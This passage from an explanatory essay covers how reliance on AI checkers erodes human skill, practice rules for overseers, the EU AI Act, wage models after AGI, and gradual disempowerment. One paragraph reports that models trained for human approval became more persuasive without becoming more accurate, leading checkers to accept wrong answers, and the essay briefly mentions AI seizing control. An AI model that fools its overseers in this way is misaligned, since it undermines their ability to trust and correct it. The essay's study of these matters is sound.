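| Strongest | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures are outputs of a model with illustrative settings. Nobody has measured them in a real organisation.

Over a long history that includes failures, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest, so it is not being careless. During failures, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. The lower overall rate probably matters more to a team that maintains a shopping website, but for a team that maintains software for drug pumps, one bad week could outweigh years of good results.

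The averages also depend on the assumption that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works. A major software update could disable the checker and introduce new bugs at the same time, and the averages would then understate the harm from the failures.

An organisation has even less reason to maintain skill if it bears only part of the harm it causes. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm keeps a skill level of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and detects 23% of errors instead of 50% when the checker first fails.

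The model's most doubtful assumption is that people and machines can replace each other. Some tools make expert judgment more valuable, for example by bringing up difficult cases that only an expert can interpret. An organisation using such a tool might invest more in skill as the tool improves. Gan and Gan acknowledge this, and also that neither the colonoscopy studies nor the pilot studies show that their model's mechanism caused the results. They propose a trial that would introduce a checker to different teams in random order and regularly test each team without it.

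### How much skill to keep in reserve

An organisation might plan to retrain its staff if the checker ever fails. The weakness of this plan is that errors keep arriving while people train. Suppose that a team needs a skill level of 1 to check work safely, that it loses 10% of its skill in each period, and that new training takes four periods to have any effect. A team that starts at exactly 1 has fallen to 0.90 by the second period, 0.81 by the third and 0.729 by the fourth. To stay at or above 1 throughout, it has to start with

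1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

On the day the checker fails, the team therefore needs 37% more skill than the task requires. If training took eight periods to have an effect, the team would need 2.09 times the required skill. The reserve can be smaller if trainees are already due to finish, or if checking by hand during the failure is enough practice to stop the decline.

Keeping a reserve of unaided skill may not be very expensive. Gan and Gan calculated the cost of requiring that staff always be able to detect at least half of all errors without the checker. In their illustration, organisations with the two weaker checkers already meet this requirement. For the organisation with the strongest checker, meeting it would raise total cost to about 15% above the minimum.

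Reviewers with less skill can also catch more errors by rejecting more work. If reviewers in that organisation wrongly rejected 20% of correct work instead of 5%, they would detect 50.6% of errors when the checker first failed, up from 21.5%. The engineer could do this by sending back any change that looked even slightly suspicious until the checker was working again. This would annoy colleagues and delay good code, but it needs no training. If the service can wait, the team could also stop releasing changes altogether.

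An organisation has to test its reviewers with the checker turned off to know whether they are skilled enough. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors in otherwise correct work, then counting the errors reviewers miss and the correct work they reject. A test with 100 faulty items and 100 correct ones could distinguish a team that detects half of errors from one that detects 90%. It would be too imprecise to detect the skill lost in a single period, so an organisation would need to repeat it over a longer time or combine results from several teams.

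Scoring the checker on the same items as the reviewers would help identify automation bias. If reviewers using the checker do worse than expected from their own skill and the information it provides, they may be deferring to it when it is wrong. This shortfall alone does not prove bias, because the reviewers and the checker could also be relying on the same evidence.

### Jobs that require regular practice

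Some regulators already set a minimum amount of practice. A US airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. An operator at a US nuclear reactor must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Operators who fall short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning to normal duty. All operators also take an operating test every year and practise responding to specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

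The reactor rules are a better model for AI oversight than the landing requirement for pilots. Landings mainly exercise control of the aircraft, which held up fairly well in Casner's study, and a pilot can make three of them without navigating by hand. The reactor rules require practice for rare events and a test of whether that practice has worked.

Encouraging practice achieves less when no one measures it. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, worried that pilots were making more errors when flying manually, encouraged airlines to let them fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency had no process to ensure that pilots stayed proficient and could not easily find out how often they flew manually.

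For doctors, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and separate records of performance with and without it. If AI does improve detection, though, real patients examined without it are more likely to leave with an adenoma that the AI would have found. Simulation avoids that problem, provided the simulated cases are hard enough.

### What EU law requires of overseers

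The European Union's AI Act covers many more jobs than the rules for pilots and reactor operators, but is much less specific about practice. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret a system's output, override it and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

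Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they could manage without it. It requires nothing like the reactor operator's quarterly shifts or annual test. For example, an insurer could appoint an experienced billing clerk to check an AI system's replies. The clerk would be competent on the first day but might not be after three years of approving replies without writing any, and the two articles set no date for testing this.

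Some vagueness is hard to avoid in a law that applies to so many kinds of work. A fixed number of hours that suited a radiologist would make little sense for someone who checks job applications. Overseers' tasks also vary. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes taking over when a system fails from detecting its errors while it runs. A person could be good at one and poor at the other, so a single test of competence might miss a serious weakness.

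Regulators could require a test without setting the same standard for everyone. Gan and Gan suggest adapting the reactor rules: a minimum amount of checking without AI, a periodic test on cases with known answers, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. Each organisation would base the amount of practice on the share of errors its staff need to detect. Such rules would address deskilling but not automation bias, because someone who passes every test without AI may still defer to it when using it.

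### Where future overseers come from

Practice can maintain only the skills someone already has. Today's overseers mostly learned theirs in junior jobs, doing work that AI now does. For example, a billing clerk who checks the replies of an insurer's AI system has handled thousands of bills and so knows which ones tend to go wrong. If the insurer hires no more billing clerks, nobody will have that experience when this one retires.

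Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll data suggest that this has begun, since the employment gap in exposed occupations is concentrated among workers aged 22 to 25. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who use AI from the start may never build the basic skills that oversight requires. The programmers who learned less about finding errors when AI wrote their code are an early sign of this. The evidence from colonoscopy is more encouraging, because the less experienced Norwegian doctors found growths at least as often after a period of using AI as before it. But each of them had already performed at least 100 colonoscopies, so the study does not show how AI would affect complete beginners.

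A shortage of overseers could take years to appear. Suppose a firm has 40 senior reviewers, loses 10% of them each year and needs six years to turn a new graduate into a replacement. If it stops hiring graduates for five years, those already in training will fill the gaps at first, and nothing will seem wrong. Then no new reviewers will arrive for five years, and the number will fall from 40 to about 24. Any extra graduates hired once managers notice the shortage will take another six years to train.

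A firm that lacks experienced reviewers can recruit them from its competitors, but if every firm cuts junior hiring, there will be too few to recruit. Each firm also has a reason to let others do the training, since a newly qualified reviewer can leave for a better offer.

Senior judgment is harder to expand quickly than basic checking. Gan and Gan give the example of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, where submissions rose by 59.8% between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled after the organisers introduced a reciprocal-reviewing requirement. The requirement did not cover area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help make decisions, and their number rose by only 31.9%. Each chair's load therefore rose from fewer than 12 papers to about 14.

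People can also develop expertise outside junior work. Gan and Gan cite a review of medical training which found that simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical education. A software firm could similarly have graduates diagnose bugs planted in old code, instead of writing the routine code that an agent now produces. Such exercises might teach error-finding faster than ordinary work, but they would probably cover a narrower range of problems. They would also cost more, because junior employees used to produce something useful while they learned.

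## Whether people who relearn stay needed

Even if the billing clerk passes the bookkeeping course and stays in practice, an AI system might still keep the same books for less. Whether anyone then needs the clerk depends on the price of the AI's work and on whether there is other work that people do better or that customers want a person to do. People who oversee AI systems also have to be able to judge work they could not have done themselves.

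### Comparative advantage and its limit

A person can be worse than AI at every task and still do something useful. Suppose an AI system can reconcile 60 accounts or settle 20 disputed bills in an hour, while a clerk can reconcile 3 accounts or settle 3 disputes. If the clerk spends an hour on disputes, the AI saves nine minutes, in which it can reconcile 9 accounts, while the clerk would have reconciled only 3 in that hour. Economists say the clerk has a comparative advantage in disputes, because the clerk gives up reconciling one account to settle each dispute, while the AI gives up three.

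However, the clerk's hour is worth only those nine minutes of computing. If computing costs $100 an hour, an employer would pay the clerk at most $15 an hour, because the AI can settle the same three disputes for that amount. If the price of computing falls to $3.33 an hour, the limit falls to 50 cents, and a course that doubled the clerk's speed would raise it only to $1. Comparative advantage ensures that the clerk can do something worth paying for, but the pay may be too low to live on.

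This limit applies to one task at a time. Someone who can also do work that AI does badly, or only at great expense, can earn more by switching to that work.

### Wages when AI can do all the work

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) applies the same reasoning to a whole economy. It assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do every kind of valuable work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. The paper classes work as bottleneck work if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, as with producing food and energy. The rest is supplementary work, which might include crafts, hospitality and customer support.

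AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Comparative advantage does not reserve any of it for them, because a bottleneck task that only people did would stay the same size while everything else grew, and would hold the economy back. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, because computing is more valuable elsewhere. In the long run, the most that a worker can earn is

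*A* × *q*

where *A* is the output from one more unit of computing, and *q* is the computing needed to replace the worker at the task that is hardest for AI. People whose best task is supplementary work that AI has not taken over earn less than this, since otherwise firms would automate it. Wages stop rising with the economy, and the share of income that goes to workers approaches zero.

That limit may be distant. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that the economy's computers can together perform about 10^21, the equivalent of only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. But computers need far fewer operations than a brain for some tasks, such as arithmetic, so this comparison is a poor guide to when any particular job will disappear.

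Restrepo also concludes that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Otherwise, workers could do better by forming a zone without AGI and producing what they produced before. The argument requires computing and human skill to be the only scarce resources, because a zone that also needed land or energy would have to compete with AI for them. It also applies only to workers as a group. When better algorithms set the pace of automation, pay for a skill can drop suddenly once AI can do the last task that needed it. Someone who retrained for that task might earn a high wage for a few years and then lose much of it.

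*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks human tasks by the computing needed to automate them. In its model, wages can rise forever if there are always enough harder tasks, but if human tasks have a maximum difficulty, wages collapse before AI reaches it.

| Scenario | Tasks left to people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year | Rise by about 2% a year |
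| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | None after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many disappear quickly, but the hardest remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Wages recover in the last case because the economy builds more machines, which makes the remaining human work scarce again. The outcome is a race between automation and investment. Suppose that harder tasks never run out and that the share of tasks left to people shrinks by *x* a year. With Korinek and Suh's settings, long-run wage growth is

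- 2*x* if *x* is at most 9%
- 2 × (18% − *x*) if *x* is between 9% and 18%
- zero, after a collapse, if *x* is above 18%

Up to a point, faster automation helps workers. The thresholds come from illustrative settings and are not estimates for any real economy. A shortage of something nobody can make more of, such as minerals, would also change the result. When Korinek and Suh added such a shortage to the business-as-usual case, wages peaked after about ten years.

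The two papers conflict less than they seem to because they measure wages against different baselines. Restrepo compares wages after AGI with wages in an economy that uses no computing. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, machines already do 61% of tasks at the start, so wages begin well above what people could earn without machines. When wages collapse, they fall back to that level, a little over a third of the starting wage. Workers could therefore be much worse off than they are today, even if they are no worse off than they would be without machines.

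### Work that might stay human

Past technologies created new jobs as well as destroying old ones. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) notes that this new work has been important but does not appear automatically. Korinek and Suh are more doubtful. They point out that writing prompts for AI is a new job that combines old abilities, such as describing a goal and evaluating a result. If AI already has the abilities a new job requires, it can do that job from the start. New jobs will support wages only if they require something that AI cannot yet do, or cannot do cheaply.

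Physical work is a better prospect for someone choosing a course now. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends Restrepo's analysis to tasks that people find easy and machines find hard, such as walking over rough ground. If computing power eventually stops growing, people can keep physical work because automating it costs too much. If computing power grows without limit, they can keep it only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate. But a 50-year-old clerk who becomes an electrician needs the work to last only about eleven years after a four-year apprenticeship, so the price of capable robots in the 2030s matters more to the clerk than either long-run result.

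Customers may also prefer a person. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that a society chooses to keep human, such as priest and judge, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even if AI could do everything. Restrepo doubts that people would keep this preference if AI did the work much better, and asks whether parents would refuse a sick child the best diagnosis because it lacked a human touch. This argument is convincing for services people buy for the result, but less so for a concert or a sports match, where the audience comes to see people perform. The board game Go became more popular after a computer beat one of its best players, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. But few people can earn a living by performing or competing.

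*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) answers Restrepo directly, arguing that people will be missed because someone has to verify what AI agents produce. Without enough human checking, it argues, agents would fill the economy with work that looks useful but does damage. This argument depends on verification remaining a human job. If AI systems learn to check one another reliably, verification will have a machine price too, and the 50-cent limit will also apply to the software engineer.

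### Judging work that one could not do

Checking is often easier than doing. Someone who could never solve a difficult sudoku can confirm in a minute that a finished one is correct. This works because a correct sudoku has features that anyone can see, but much professional work lacks such features. Accounts can balance even when a payment has gone to the wrong customer. An engineer can run a program on a thousand inputs and miss the one that lets an intruder in. To find that flaw, the engineer may need to understand the code as well as its author.

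Experiments in 2024 found that people can judge some answers they could not have produced, but AI can also learn to fool them. Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they were not allowed to read. Two AI models argued for opposing answers and quoted the text. People who read the debate chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had no help. These judges lacked information rather than skill, so the result may not extend to an engineer who has all the code but cannot understand it.

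Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models to produce answers that people approve of. The models became more convincing but no better at the tasks. People with a few minutes to check each answer accepted wrong ones more often than before the training, by 24 percentage points for reading questions and 18 for programming. These models were much weaker than today's.

### What chess and Go players learned from AI

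Overseers might keep up by learning from the systems they check. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and plays far better than any person. They searched its internal calculations for concepts that explained why it preferred one plan to another. They kept only concepts that helped a weaker version of the program improve and seemed absent from human games.

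Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on 13 of these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The grandmasters' success rate rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero placed a bishop where it would provoke a small weakness near the opposing king, which allowed a queen sacrifice several moves later. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural square for the bishop.

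The experiment had no comparison group, so the grandmasters may have improved because the second set of puzzles was easier or because they had learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. The experiment also didn't test whether the grandmasters could notice when a program is wrong, which oversight requires. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so the grandmasters got better scores by predicting a program that is nearly always right.

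The evidence from Go covers many more people. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.86 million professional moves from between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each move, a superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning and compared it with the chance after the program's own choice. The quality of moves barely changed for 66 years, then rose after 2016 and 2017, when the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol and other strong programs appeared.

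Familiar moves improved by 0.60 points on the researchers' quality index. Novel moves, which created a sequence of positions nobody had played before, improved by 1.11 points. They went from being 0.61 points worse than other moves to 0.09 points worse.

Players learned more than the program's answers. Moves that differed from the program's choice also improved, and so did moves 21 to 50, by which time almost every game is new. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment that helps to do so. Korean professionals who could not use the new programs because they were doing military service when the programs came out did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

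Bilalić and colleagues also cite a finding that is less encouraging for older overseers, which is that younger Go players gained considerably more than older ones. The difference could reflect how much each group used the programs as well as how easily they learned. Bilalić and colleagues also analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite chess players and found that the newest programs produced no clear improvement among the very best. They suggest that older chess programs were already so far ahead of people that the new ones had little to add.

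Even the Go players who improved remain far weaker than AI. *Opening strategies in the game of go* gives AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, a rating of 5,185, while no person has exceeded 3,900. By the standard rating formula, a player at 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. A professional who studies with AI plays better but adds almost nothing to the program's choice of moves.

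### Why other work is harder to learn from AI

Go players learn who won within hours, and a program can score every move they made. They can try a new idea in dozens of games and drop it if it fails. But a clerk who oversees an insurer's AI system may hear about a wrongly refused claim only if the customer complains, and a security flaw can stay hidden in software for years. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because a new idea is easier to test there than in science or medicine.

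The rules of a game also define what counts as success. Doctors can disagree about whether a longer life is worth a painful treatment, and an AI system that predicts survival accurately does not settle that disagreement. If learning from AI depends on feedback, experts should learn most on narrow questions with quick answers. A laboratory can tell a doctor within days whether a growth in the bowel was an adenoma, but nobody may ever find out whether another treatment would have worked better. The results from games are therefore good evidence that experts can keep learning from a system that surpasses them, but they provide little evidence that experts can supervise one.

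### Influence when nobody needs the work

People have some influence because others depend on their labour. Restrepo observes that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but after full automation their work would not be missed. Strikes would then lose their force. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* lists bargaining power, status and social ties among the things that work provides, and distinguishes losing paid tasks from losing valued roles.

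Economic relevance means being able to do work that others will pay for. Authority is the right to make decisions that others must follow, and a person can have it without being economically relevant. Retired people vote, for example, and a judge's ruling is binding even if an AI system could have written a better one.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people who lost their economic relevance would slowly lose their influence too, a process they called gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the idea, contrasts it with older scenarios in which AI systems suddenly seize control. In Kulveit's account, no AI system has to seek power. A government that needs its citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers has a practical reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and AI systems do the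 work, that reason weakens. Something similar happens in companies and in culture, and a loss of influence in one area makes it harder to resist in the others.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson agrees that cultures have so far had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, and that AI could remove that constraint. But in *Also very rough response*, an online exchange with Kulveit's side, he argues that people could own the AI systems and have AI advisers invest for them. Income from capital would then replace wages, and he argues that people would lose control only if the AI systems badly disobeyed their owners or a few people took most of the power.

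Kulveit's side replies that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Someone who can still work will not starve if they lose their savings, but someone who lives on investments might starve if they lose those. They also note that Britain collects taxes in the King's name, although the King now has little say in how the government spends them. Another participant objects that kings lost power through civil war, executions and revolution, rather than gradually and unnoticed. That history suggests people would notice and resist, though many kings who resisted still lost.

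The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that people use their votes to regulate AI through elected representatives, and that governments share the gains through tax credits or a basic income. This is a good answer to the claim that people must lose their influence along with their wages, since nobody has to be productive to vote. But this remedy assumes that voters and officials would still understand enough to use their power. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that they might not, because people lose some of their ability to judge each time an institution bypasses them. Eventually they would still have the vote but lack the expertise to challenge an AI system's decisions. The paper offers a theory rather than measurements, but airline pilots' loss of navigation skills makes it plausible.

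### What reserved decisions require of people

A law could require a person to make certain decisions, such as sentencing a defendant or going to war. Reserving a few decisions for people would reduce output far less than slowing automation in general. In Korinek and Suh's model, a government that slowed automation to maximise wage growth would eventually give up almost all of the output the economy could have produced.

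The person in charge would not need to be able to do the AI system's work. A minister who approves a benefits system designed by AI does not need to know how to program it, but does need to decide what it is for, understand who would lose money and ask which options the AI left out. These abilities depend largely on accumulated knowledge, which declines little with age. A 50-year-old clerk who has dealt with angry customers for twenty years might therefore judge such a system better than a young programmer.

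Factual claims are harder to handle. Ministers already rely on experts whose work they could not do, but rival experts can expose one another's mistakes. If every adviser uses the same AI model, they may all make the same mistake. At least a few people then need enough technical skill to test the model independently, though most voters and officials do not.

The person also has to be able to refuse. If a benefits office can no longer pay anyone without its AI system, an official with the legal right to switch it off will hesitate to do so, even when the fault is clear. The office would need staff who could run a basic service by hand while someone fixed the problem.

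A government that reserves a decision for people would also have to fund their training, or require the organisations that use AI to fund it, because employers have little commercial reason to keep people competent to make that decision.
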